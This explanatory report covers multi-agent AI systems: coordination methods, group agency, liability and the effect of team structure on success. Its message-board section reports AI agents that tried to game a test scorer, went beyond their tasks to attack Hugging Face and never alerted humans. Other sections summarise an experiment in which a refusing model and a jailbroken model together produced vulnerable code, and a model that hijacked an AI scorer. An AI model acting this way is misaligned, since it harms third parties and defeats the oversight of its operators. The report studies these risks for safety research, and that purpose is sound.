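To test the cause, Venkatesh and Cui changed how much merging took place. Their method, Deficit-Triggered Integration, keeps a running score for each cascade:

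1. Count the events so far, t, and the merges so far, M.
2. Estimate how much the cascade has branched, as P = a t^β_c. The values of a and β_c come from earlier runs on the same type of task and topology.
3. Calculate the deficit, P − M.
4. If the deficit passes a threshold, stop new branching for the moment and have an agent combine the latest claim from each branch, resolving disagreements where it can.
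5. Send the combined claim to everyone, and start counting again with t = 0 and M = 1.

For example, let a be 0.2, β_c be 1 and the threshold be 5. If nobody has merged anything, the 26th event triggers a merge, because 0.2 × 26 = 5.2. If agents have already merged twice, the 36th event triggers it. The method therefore doesn't intervene if a group is already combining its work. The real threshold was one standard deviation above the average deficit at which cascades had ended in the earlier runs.

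The method raised task success by 2.07% for question answering in a chain and by 12.34% for planning in a densely connected network. These gains are relative, so a 12.34% gain would raise a 50% success rate to about 56%. Large cascades still occurred, but they involved more merging and less contradiction.

This is better evidence than the correlation because the researchers intervened, and the gains were largest where branching had most exceeded merging. It does not conclusively show that timing matters, because each forced merge also adds a model call and gives every agent a fresh summary, which might help regardless of when the merge happens. Forcing the same number of merges at random moments would show how much the trigger itself contributes.

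### A message board with 1,200 agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated shared a message board and organised themselves on a larger scale, without any researcher planning it. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which each agent had to use one specified software flaw. About 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the improvised board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

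Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the incident for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they left most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. These agents made mistakes, often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and may have overstated how well the group coordinated. The investigators also could not rule out that the agents doing the reading lied. The transcripts were missing some activity, and OpenAI removed some details before publication. The episodes supported by quoted messages are therefore more reliable than the counts.

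ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents stuck on such tasks all wanted a general way to fool the automated scorer, which gave agents with quite different tasks a reason to cooperate. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed interest in learning about the scorer, 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not have time to check these labels closely.

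Agents often shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and some risked their own runs to get information for the others. Many of the volunteers thought they had already spoiled their own chances, so some of this help involved little sacrifice. One described its own utility as "maybe already near zero". A recruiter pressed another agent to keep a promise to take part in a risky experiment, arguing that the agent had nothing to lose and the result could save hundreds of others. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, so their habit of helping may have been partly designed, although nobody designed this group.

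Agents also treated what others were doing as a reason to continue. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted this, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

**Leaders.** The board began with a request for help from an agent called PHASEONE10841, which had concluded that its task was impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. After about ten hours, a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget introduced itself as PHASEONE[big] (the investigators' brackets replace part of the name). The first agent gave its notes to the new one, which took over. The new agent reasoned that it should delegate rather than handle everything itself, and sent hundreds of assignments.

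While it was active, PHASEONE[big] sent about 10% of assignments on the board. Its share was closer to 20% on 9 July and had fallen to about 5% by the 11th, as other coordinators took charge of the attack. These estimates are rough because they compare two different ways of counting assignments. PHASEONE[big] influenced more agents than it messaged directly, because agents passed on parts of their assignments. Of 30 agents sampled at random, nine had received work that originated with it. Because the sample is small, the true share could be from about 15% to 49%.

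Nobody appointed this agent, and it could not force others to obey, but it had its predecessor's notes and a large budget, which OpenAI had set. The agents were therefore unequal from the start, which makes the case weaker evidence for reinforced routing than it may appear. In Venkatesh and Cui's groups, agents started out equal and the differences between them came from early attention.

Much of the group's work went into dealing with a check that probably didn't exist. The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained in the wrong way. As far as Wijk and colleagues understand, the scorer didn't do this and would have accepted answers that the agents had worked out within hours. PHASEONE10841 passed the mistaken belief on to its successor, which organised hundreds of agents around that belief. The investigators think the group achieved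 some things no single agent could have, but they can't say how much the coordination advanced the group's goals and how much it was a distraction. Controlled experiments that compare self-organised groups with imposed hierarchies are a better guide to how much coordination helps.

### How mailboxes caught on

The board soon had so many messages that reading the full list was a burden. On the evening of 9 July, an agent created a separate mailbox where others could leave it messages. It announced the mailbox to the group, but nobody ever used it.

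About five hours later, a second agent, 23619E, ran into the same problem and came up with the same solution, apparently independently. It announced its mailbox and asked others to reply there. A few minutes later it set out to write to 23619B, an agent that seemed to have the same task, but found that 23619B had no mailbox and went back to posting on the main board. About five hours after that, 23619B left a message in 23619E's mailbox. By 11 July that mailbox held 12 messages, and 23619B had a mailbox of its own.

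The idea then spread by imitation. About eight hours after 23619E's invention, a third mailbox appeared, and within seven minutes another agent had examined it and decided to copy the "new convention". That agent's mailbox collected 124 entries. The investigators' software counted about 19,500 messages that used mailboxes by the end of 13 July.

Like a letter in the naming game, a mailbox is worth little unless others use it too, and this one began with a pair of agents that had reason to write to each other. Unlike a letter, it also solved a practical problem, which may be why two agents invented it separately. The first mailbox failed even though the idea was useful. One failure and one success are too few to tell whether the regular partner, the timing or chance made the difference.

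### Holds and vetoes

Agents also developed rules for sharing files and equipment. They used "hold" to ask others to leave something alone and "veto" to block a proposal, and only a file's "owner" had the right to change it.

In one case these rules worked well. A shared file disappeared while its owner, B, was not responding. A teammate, D, had a copy, but replacing the file would break the rule that only the owner could write to it. D remembered that another agent had once waited before stepping in during an emergency. It followed that precedent by announcing a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. B later returned, thanked D for taking over and agreed to make no changes of its own.

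In another case, an agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the group for consent. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (an attempt to manipulate a person). The first agent dropped the idea, even though both agents were using a system that the group had broken into.

The same rules also failed. One agent proposed something risky, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when none came. Silence counted as consent, although it could equally mean that nobody had read the message. Another agent placed a hold on a shared code repository and then found that somebody had changed the code anyway, so its next job would have run the wrong program. Holds were voluntary, and an agent that hadn't seen one couldn't follow it. Parnas's modules avoid this problem because the program itself enforces the limit.

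Any agent could also post under any name. On 13 July, one agent apologised for accidentally impersonating another and setting off an action that nobody wanted. Agents then began to attach cryptographic signatures to their messages, which let others check that a message came from whoever had first claimed the name. By the end of the day, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

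### When the coordinators stopped

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside the group shut them down. The investigators had identified eleven main coordinators of the attack, and all were gone by early that morning. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply.

This does not establish that the group depended on its leaders, because many ordinary agents stopped at the same time. The attack had also produced little that helped with the scorer, and on the 13th Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. Measuring how much the coordinators mattered would require stopping only them.

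Some of the organisation survived them. On 13 July, an agent called CDA23 became an important coordinator, and it seems to have developed the signature scheme so that agents could prove who was issuing a hold or a veto. The old messages also recorded the group's conventions, so newcomers could learn them without meeting the agents that had started them. A later wave of agents found the board after 13 July and began signing their messages too.

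## Why safe agents may not make a safe group

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, observed that developers were testing AI systems in isolation even though the systems would soon interact. Testing this way is enough only if safe agents make a safe group. People who expect alignment of the individual model (getting it to act on the wishes and values of those it serves) to do most of the work rely on something like this argument:

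1. Each agent behaves acceptably when tested alone.
2. Working in the group does not put any agent in conditions that the tests left out.
3. Whenever the group does harm, some agent has done something unacceptable.
4. Therefore, the group behaves acceptably.

If a harmful group must contain an agent that acted unacceptably, and tests of individual agents would have caught that agent, then a group whose agents all passed is safe. International guidance already rejects this conclusion. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises testing for behaviour that emerges from interaction even if each agent has passed on its own. Anyone who agrees with that advice has to say which of the two premises is false.

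### Passing a test alone

A test can show that failures are rare, but not that they never happen. An agent that does something harmful in one task out of 1,000 has a 74% chance of completing 300 test tasks without a failure. If 1,000 copies of it then do one task each, the chance that at least one does harm is 63%. One agent doing 1,000 tasks would carry the same risk, but a large group reaches that many tasks quickly.

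An agent may also pass a safety test because it lacks the ability to do harm, which another agent can supply. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which Jones and colleagues combined Claude 3 Opus, which was capable but refused harmful requests, with a weaker Llama 2 model whose safeguards they had bypassed. Each model alone produced the vulnerable code they wanted less than 3% of the time. When they gave the difficult but innocent-looking parts to Claude and the rest to Llama, the pair succeeded 43% of the time. These are old models and a human planned the division of work, so the figures are weak evidence of what current agents would do unprompted. But they show that a model's test results can change when another model is available to work with it.

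Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each lack it. In their small-scale example, one agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses trends, and an orchestrator writes a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. A developer who checked each model for dangerous abilities could miss one that only the network has.

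The best reply to this concern is that the worst behaviour so far has come from agents that were already unsafe. A commenter on the forum post *no amount of cooperation philosophy is going to save us* argues that the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 individually cared more about their goal than about the law, and knows of no group dynamic that caused the attack. This argument understates the group's role, since at least one agent took its peers' participation as a reason to continue. But the commenter is right that the attack can't show that safe agents make an unsafe group, because nobody had shown that these agents were safe.

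### Conditions that only a group creates

An agent may behave differently with other agents than with people. Hammond and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model on 120 invented documents describing how people manipulate language models with planted instructions, then asked it to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score. When told that another model would score the reviews, it tried to hijack the scorer in 4% of cases, and obtained scores of 1,000 on a scale with a maximum of 10. When told that a person would score them, it never tried. A tester who used only human scorers could therefore have missed the behaviour. The experiment doesn't show how common such behaviour is, because the training documents had described the trick.

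Agents in a group also face pressure from the majority. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports measurements of how often agents choose an opinion as its support in the group changes, for groups of 20 to 500. The results fit an S-shaped curve. A simple curve of this type is

P(A) = ½ (1 + tanh(βm + h))

Here m is the share of agents holding opinion A minus the share holding opinion B, β is the pull of the majority, and h is the agent's own leaning. Suppose β is 2 and h is −0.4. When the group is evenly split, an agent chooses A only 31% of the time, so a tester would conclude that it prefers B. When everyone else holds A, it chooses A 96% of the time. If agents keep updating, a large group that starts with more than about 72% on A settles at about 94% on A. If it starts lower, nearly everyone ends up on B. Identical agents can therefore produce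 a good or a bad outcome depending on where the group starts.

In the three models the study measured, the majority's influence stayed about the same or grew slightly in larger groups, while the agents' own leaning tended to weaken. A test on a small group may therefore understate the risk in a large one. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) also reports that interaction could amplify a model's bias, create a new one or override the model's own preference. The effect of group size was non-linear and differed between models.

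Broader tests of individual agents could catch some of these problems. A tester can show a single agent a made-up majority and measure the whole curve, and a few well-chosen records would have exposed the hidden preference for M in the naming game. But the tester has to know which situations the group will create, and that takes a model of the group or a trial run. This is harder when the other agents belong to somebody else. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes groups that one organisation governs, groups in which several organisations share rules, and open environments with no central authority. In an open environment, a company can't test its agent with every other agent it will eventually meet.

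### Harm without a culprit

In 2011, two Amazon booksellers priced a biology textbook with programs that tracked each other's prices, and the listing eventually reached $23,698,655.93, according to *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026). Sensible rules could produce such a price. Suppose one seller always charges 1% less than its rival, and the rival always charges 25% more than the first seller. Either rule would be harmless against a competitor with a fixed price, but together they multiply the price by 0.99 × 1.25, or about 1.24, in every round. A $50 book would pass $23 million after 62 rounds.

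Other cases are more harmful than an absurd listing because they cost people money. Baronchelli cites a simulation by Calvano and colleagues in which simple learning programs came to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found the same with agents built on language models. Customers pay more, as they would under a price-fixing agreement, even though the agents have made no agreement.

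Defenders of individual alignment can argue that these agents were badly aligned, because a decent seller would stop at an absurd price and wouldn't exploit its customers. They can also point out that small changes to the agents' instructions altered how far prices rose in the study by Fish and colleagues, so developers can influence the group through its members.

The disagreement depends on what "acceptable" means. Hammond and colleagues use "alignment" narrowly, to mean serving the person or company the agent represents, and a pricing agent that earns its owner more money is aligned in that sense. Under a stricter standard, an agent is acceptable only if it never contributes to a harmful pattern. The third premise then holds, because every harm of this kind involves an unacceptable act. But testing an agent alone can't establish the first premise, because whether its price contributes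 to a harmful pattern depends on the other sellers.

*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) illustrates a different problem with the example of a hundred fishing boats that hear a radio warning that whales are nearby. Ninety turn back, and the other ten return with a full catch, so fewer captains may heed the warning next time. Bariach and Law use "unruly swarms" for populations whose interactions produce behaviour that remains unpredictable even if each agent is aligned individually. They give two reasons to expect such swarms: aligned agents don't necessarily make an aligned collective, and no environment will contain only aligned agents. The example supports only the second reason, because the harm comes from the ten captains who ignored the warning.

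A small change to the story illustrates how individually harmless actions can add up to harm. Suppose the fish can replace 80 tonnes a day, and each of the hundred boats takes one tonne, a legal and modest catch. The stock shrinks by 20 tonnes a day, although no single catch would matter. The captains need a shared quota, and none of them can set one alone. Bariach and Law still call training safe agents essential, and accept that safer agents probably make a safer environment overall.

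### Three reviewers and one code change

A group can also go wrong because of how it combines its members' judgments. Suppose three agents review a change to a program, and the policy is to approve the change only if it passes its tests and stays within the scope of the task.

| | Passes its tests? | Within scope? | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent B | yes | no | no |
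| Agent C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each of the three agents applies the policy correctly to its own judgments. A majority thinks the change passes its tests and a majority thinks it is within scope, but a majority wants to reject it. The program that counts the votes will approve the change if it takes a majority on each condition and then applies the policy, but will reject the change if it counts only the final verdicts. Because the outcome depends on the counting method, testing the agents would not tell us which action to expect.

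This is the discursive dilemma. In 2002, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that, for linked questions like these, no voting rule can accept every consistent set of individual opinions, count all voters equally, decide every question in the same way from the votes on that question alone, and still always give a complete and consistent set of answers. Taking votes only on the conditions gives consistent answers because the rule ignores the voters' opinions on the final verdict.

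The choice of rule affects how often the group makes each kind of mistake. Suppose each agent judges each condition correctly 80% of the time, and all the errors are independent:

| | Majority on each condition | Majority on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Approves a change that meets both conditions | 80% | 70% |
| Approves a change that passes its tests but is out of scope | 9% | 7% |

Counting verdicts lets through fewer bad changes but blocks more good ones. A team that can easily undo a change might accept the extra risk of the other rule, but a team that runs a hospital's software probably shouldn't. Agents built on similar models would have more mistakes in common, so the real figures could be worse under either rule.

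Recording all three majorities creates another danger. The log would list the change as passing its tests, within scope and rejected. A later agent that knows the policy but reads only the first two entries could reasonably merge the change. Responsibility for this problem lies with whoever designed the voting rather than with the agents, so anyone checking whether the group is safe has to examine the voting rule as well as the agents.

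### When is a group an agent?

List and Pettit built an account of group agency partly on this dilemma. To keep its positions consistent, a group must sometimes adopt one that most of its members reject, as the reviewers do if they approve the change. An observer then can't infer the group's position on a question from what most members think about it. In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, List and Pettit argue that some organised groups, such as companies and states, are agents in their own right.

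List returned to the idea in October 2026, in *Q&A: Christian List on Swarms* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026). He said that to be an agent, a system must represent its environment, have goals, and be able to act on its environment to pursue them. A crowd moving through a public square may show emergent patterns, but it does not meet these conditions. List described companies and churches as the first artificial agents, so people have long experience of the moral and legal problems they raise.

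List cited research on pooling judgments when asked whether recent incidents were early signs of group agency. In the 1990s, Nicholas Miller scored multiple-choice exams for an imaginary student who always gave the most common answer in the class. This student did much better on average than the real ones. But the imaginary student has no goals of its own, so a group can be more competent than its members without being an agent.

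Hammond and colleagues suggest ascribing a goal to a group when this helps predict its behaviour. It makes little sense to say that one termite aims to build a mound, but ascribing that goal to the colony helps predict what it does. Jan Kulveit, one of Hammond's co-authors, uses the term "hierarchical agency" for agents made up of other agents, with goals at more than one level. Game theory has concepts for how agents on the same level cooperate or threaten one another. Kulveit wants comparable concepts for relations between levels, such as a company exploiting its staff or a faction taking over a company.

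Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, supply part of such a theory. Their simplest example is an actor-critic system, a common design in machine learning. The actor picks actions that the critic rates highly, and the critic tries to predict each action's reward. Neither aims to maximise the reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a one-step version, an observer can still treat the pair as a single agent that maximises the reward, and will correctly predict how the pair responds to changes.

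They also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, whose votes set each country's pollution level. They changed the citizens' preferences and tested how well they could predict the new levels by treating each country as one agent with its own goals. The baseline prediction was no change.

| How citizens' votes set the level | Error, country as one agent | Error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
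| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves, a rule that makes voters pay for their effect on others | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Thinking of a country as an agent was useful under the first two rules but worse than useless under random choice. As with the reviewers, the result depended on the rule for combining opinions. The random case is less informative than it looks, because no description of the country could predict which citizen the lottery would pick.

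Anything would pass the test for being an agent if we said that it was indifferent between all outcomes, so Jørgensen and colleagues also require an agent's behaviour to change with its circumstances. They prove that, under certain conditions, a group is not an agent in this fuller sense if the members behind its decisions would all keep the same policies even if the environment or the other agents worked differently.

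The strongest evidence that a swarm of AI agents is itself an agent would be a group goal that differs from the members' goals and predicts what the swarm does after someone interferes with it. For example, the swarm might keep pursuing its old aim after an operator replaced half the members with newcomers that had other assignments. It would be evidence against agency if the members behaved much the same after the operator cut the links between them, or if the swarm's aim changed with whichever member had posted most recently.

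Finding a way round an obstacle is weaker evidence that a group is an agent, because members that each wanted the same thing would also find one. The July 2026 swarm is therefore a doubtful case, since many of its members wanted to fool the scorer before they met. In *AI: the swarm is here*, Baronchelli calls the swarm's behaviour coordination and sees in it a new capacity for organised action without a central mind. A swarm with that capacity can be dangerous whether or not it is an agent.

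### Who is responsible

Suppose the vote-counting program approves the code change, which then deletes customers' records because it went outside its scope. Agent B correctly judged the change out of scope. Agent C wrongly judged it in scope but still voted to reject it, and agent A made an honest mistake. Blaming the agents achieves little. The obvious people to hold responsible are those who chose the voting rule and let three fallible reviewers control customers' data.

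In other cases nobody made such a choice. List calls it a responsibility gap when a system causes harm that nobody can trace to particular people. A court can hold a company liable even if no employee, manager or director is individually at fault, so the law does not treat harm by companies like an avalanche, for which nobody is to blame. Tomašev and colleagues take this as a sign that the problem is manageable for groups of agents too.

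List himself raises a weak point in the comparison. A court can take a company's assets, but it is unclear what it could take from a group of AI agents. If the law made a swarm liable and the swarm owned nothing, the victims would get no compensation and the swarm's owners might escape liability. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents put down a deposit before taking on high-stakes tasks. The deposit would go to the injured party if the agent acted maliciously or negligently. They would also tie every agent to a legally identified owner. In a 2021 paper, List argued that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can function as moral agents or someone has accepted liability for them. Regulators could apply the second condition without deciding whether a swarm is an agent.

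Existing law would cover some cases. Hammond and colleagues note that several parties can be jointly liable for one harm, which helps when many agents contributed to it. But liability often depends on whether someone failed to take reasonable care, and it isn't yet clear what developers and users should expect of even a single agent. Both may escape liability if neither could have foreseen the harm.

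Prices and conventions that emerge from many separate deals are the hardest case. Baronchelli borrows Thomas Hobbes's distinction between the actor, who makes an agreement on someone's behalf, and the author, who authorised it and is bound by it. Although each deal between two agents has authors, nobody authorised the going price that results from thousands of deals. Baronchelli therefore asks whether a person harmed by such an outcome can reach somebody with the authority to put it right.

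People may also lose out without knowing it. In a marketplace Anthropic ran in December 2025, Claude agents traded for 69 employees, some of whom had a weaker model acting for them. Baronchelli reports that in two simulated runs, the same broken folding bike sold for $38 with the weaker agent and $65 with the stronger one. The people with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage, and gave their deals almost the same fairness ratings as everyone else.

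## How team structure affects success and errors

Giving a task to several agents instead of one can raise the success rate by four-fifths or cut it by more than two-thirds, depending on the task and how the agents are connected. Both figures come from Kim and colleagues, who compared single agents with independent agents, an orchestrator with workers, peers, and a mixture of the last two. Two other often-quoted results from the same paper are much less certain than these: groups stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time, and independent agents amplify errors 17-fold.

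### What Kim and colleagues compared

They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model worked alone and in the four kinds of group on four sets of tasks. Eight of the models did the same on two more sets, for a total of 260 configurations. Groups normally had three workers, plus an orchestrator if the arrangement included one. Tools and task instructions were the same throughout.

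Comparing groups with single agents is fair only if both get similar amounts of computing. Kim and colleagues set the same maximum number of total iterations for every system, so each agent in a group got fewer, and they report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. The match was still loose, since orchestrated groups took 27.7 turns on average and single agents 7.2. Their overall success rates were about the same (46.3% and 46.6%), but the groups had only a third as many successes per token, so they must have used about three times as many tokens. The extra computing may therefore account for part of the gain when a group did better than a single agent, and groups that did worse did so despite using more.

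The table gives the single agents' average success rate on each set of tasks, and how much higher or lower the groups' rates were in relative terms:

| Task | One agent | Independent | Orchestrator | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
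| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% | −6.5% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

Success on financial analysis rose from 34.9% to 63.1% with an orchestrator, while success on crafting fell from 56.8% to 17.0% with independent agents. In relative terms, the mixture gained 73.1% on financial analysis and lost less than the other groups on crafting (39.1%) and software (2.1%). Groups did 0.3% worse than single agents on average across all tasks, because large gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Small differences on the software and command-line tasks mean little, because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks there and its success rate could be off by about 20 percentage points.

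### Why finance gained and crafting lost

Kim and colleagues use records of individual runs to explain the extremes. In the merger example, news, filings and operations are separate lines of research, so three workers can investigate more than a single agent can, and the orchestrator can combine their findings.

A single agent can craft a diorite wall in three turns. It looks up the recipe, moves six blocks of diorite into the crafting grid, and crafts the wall. An orchestrated group assigned one agent to look up the recipe, a second to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. But looking up a recipe is instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent had useful work. The group used much of its budget on messages the task didn't require.

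Independent agents probably did worst at crafting because nothing reconciled their work. A program can join three separate reports on a company end to end and the result is still useful, but joining three attempts at a sequence of moves does not produce one good sequence.

Kim and colleagues also gave each set of tasks a complexity score, and suggest that groups help below about 0.40. The scores explain less than the traces do, because financial analysis (0.407) and crafting (0.419) score almost the same, although groups did very well at one and very badly at the other. The scores also depend partly on how much groups had struggled with each task, so they can't independently explain why groups struggled. A better guide is whether the work divides into parts that agents can do separately.

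Larger groups need disproportionately more turns. A single agent took 7.2 turns, while a curve fitted to the averages predicts about 157 for ten agents. In a test with up to nine agents, groups built on Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) offers a simple reason for such limits. If N workers each send m tokens, the orchestrator can read everything only while Nm fits in its context window. Beyond that point, each new report displaces or dilutes the others, which worsens the merging bottleneck.

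Kim and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models from the same company in orchestrated groups doing web research. For all three companies, groups with a weak orchestrator and strong workers scored two to five percentage points higher than groups with a strong orchestrator and weak workers. This difference is small for a test of 100 tasks, but it counts against the intuition that the best model should be in charge.

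### The 45% threshold

The threshold comes from an equation that Kim and colleagues fitted to all 260 configurations. Adding agents has a small positive effect on success, with a coefficient of 0.040, and this effect shrinks as the single agent's success rate P rises, with a coefficient of −0.236. The two cancel when

0.040 − 0.236 P = 0

which gives P = 0.17. The variables are in standard deviations from the average, and Kim and colleagues convert this to a success rate of about 45%. The idea behind it is reasonable: a strong agent leaves less room for improvement, while coordination costs as much as before.

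The statistical evidence for this threshold is weak. The 95% interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the threshold could be anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it, even if the second coefficient were exact. The second coefficient is also no longer significant (p = 0.105) once the analysis allows for correlation between results on the same set of tasks. Kim and colleagues still call saturation their most robust finding, because the single agent's success rate remains a significant predictor in its own right (p = 0.004). But that coefficient is positive, so it shows that groups do better on tasks where single agents also do better, which is a different claim from saturation. One related term remains significant (p = 0.030) and suggests that arrangements with more error amplification at trace level do relatively worse when single agents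 are strong.

On the software and command-line tasks, the rule correctly predicted whether a group would do better or worse than a single agent in 15 of 16 cases. Each case used the best of the four group arrangements, chosen after the results were known, which biases the comparison in favour of groups. Single agents averaged only 34% on the command-line tasks, so the rule predicts that groups will do better there, but three of the four arrangements did worse on average.

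Chance can also make a threshold appear where none exists. Suppose an agent that normally solves 8 of 20 tasks has a bad run and solves 5. This lowers its measured baseline by 15 percentage points and raises the group's apparent gain by the same amount. A lucky run does the reverse, so low baselines tend to go with large gains even if the group adds nothing. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, prove that the measured slope of gain against baseline is λβ − (1 − λ), where β is the true slope and λ is the share of the variation in measured baselines that reflects real ability. If β is 0 and λ is 0.8, the measured slope is −0.2.

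### Later tests of the threshold

Yang and Shi avoided this problem by measuring each model's ability on one set of tasks and the gain on another. Their agents handled airline, retail and telecom enquiries from a simulated customer. In the group, an orchestrator talked to the customer, only a second agent could use tools, and a third advised on company policy. They registered their plan in advance and ran about 7,950 conversations.

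The group did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and domain that passed the study's basic checks, and tied in the other. The average loss was 28 percentage points. In two combinations the single agent's success rate was clearly below 45%, where the rule predicts that a group will do better, but the rate fell from 32.7% with the single agent to 19.3% with the group in one, and from 34.0% to 12.0% in the other. With no limit on tokens, the group at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens. Dividing the work did not measurably reduce the number of wrongful changes to customers' records.

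However, this group's orchestrator could not see the tool definitions, and only a quarter of its orders to change a record went through exactly as written. When Yang and Shi showed it the definitions in a small trial, 13 of 18 did, but they did not repeat the full experiment. The result is strong evidence against that design but weaker evidence about orchestrated groups in general. It also leaves open whether gains shrink as models improve, because the estimated slope of −0.41 could be anything from −1.51 to 0.68.

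*PACE* combined results from nine studies and found no break at 45%. Its audit also shows that a group's apparent advantage depends heavily on the baseline. In one of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time, which beat a single run (67.0%) but not a majority vote on the agents' answers from before the debate (74.7%). Across the studies, groups beat a single run in 123 comparisons that also included repeated sampling, but in 53 of these they had no advantage over the repeated samples.

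All nine models in the main experiment are now out of date, and Anthropic withdrew one of them, Claude Sonnet 3.7, before Kim and colleagues could run it on the last two sets of tasks. They also tried three newer models on web research, which newer ones have since replaced in turn:

| Model | One agent | Best group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 48% |

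The weaker single agents gained more, which fits the rule, but chance variation in the baselines would produce the same pattern. These results support a loose version of the rule, that a strong single agent is hard to beat, but not a dividing line at 45%.

### Tools and the limits of the equation

The equation has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, so it accounts for about 37% of the variation in success among configurations left out of the fit. A much simpler version that uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360. Detailed measures of coordination, such as message density and duplicated work, therefore add almost nothing to the forecast.

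Kim and colleagues report better results for choosing between arrangements. The equation correctly predicted the best one for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random guessing and 54% for predictions based on ability alone. Those configurations came from the same sets of tasks as the rest of the data. For the three newer models, the equation predicted every time that the mixture would be best, but it never was.

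They also conclude that groups are at a disadvantage on tasks with many tools, but the statistical evidence does not show this. The disadvantage is plausible, since splitting a fixed budget leaves each agent less room to work through a complicated set of tools. However, the equation includes a term that multiplies a system's efficiency (its success rate divided by its relative number of turns) by the number of tools, and this term has a coefficient of −0.096 (p = 0.002). The negative sign means that efficient systems do relatively worse as tools are added. Single agents are the most efficient systems in the study, so this term, taken alone, favours groups. It also loses significance when the analysis allows for related results (p = 0.205). A separate term for overhead and tools does point against groups, but it was not significant even before that adjustment (p = 0.211).

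The success rates also show no clear penalty for groups on tasks with more tools. Peers gained 5.6% on the office tasks, which had the most tools (16). Groups did worst at crafting, which had about four tools.

### Two kinds of error amplification

Kim and colleagues use "error amplification" for two quantities. The task-level quantity is the group's failure rate divided by the single agent's. The trace-level quantity is an estimate of how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in each run's records. The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level estimates.

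| | Independent | Orchestrator | Peers | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace level | 17.2 | 4.4 | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Task level, from overall success rates | 1.18 | 1.01 | 0.98 | 1.03 |

The paper reports task-level factors of about 1.1 to 1.3, slightly above what its success rates imply. Independent agents succeeded 37.0% of the time overall, which gives a factor of (1 − 0.370) / (1 − 0.466) = 1.18. The factor varies more across individual tasks. It was 0.57 for orchestrated groups on financial analysis and 1.92 for independent agents on crafting.

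The factor of 17.2 cannot be a ratio of failure rates. Single agents failed 53.4% of the time, so even a group that failed every task would fail only 1.87 times as often. Saying that independent agents "make 17 times as many errors" is therefore wrong.

The trace-level figure is also hard to interpret for independent agents, which have the highest value even though they exchange no messages and the paper records no coordination failures among them. Kim and colleagues estimated one value per arrangement and applied it to every task. In the full equation, the figure did not predict success by itself (p = 0.658).

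Their direct counts of mistakes are more informative, and checking does seem to reduce errors. Groups whose members could check one another made an average of 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents, while independent agents made 4.6% more. Single agents left out facts they had already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% for orchestrated groups. The mixture had coordination failures in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% under an orchestrator.

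### A simple model of checking

Checking matters more as a task gets longer. Suppose a task has n subtasks, errors are independent, and any uncorrected error spoils the result.

1. A worker gets a subtask wrong with probability p.
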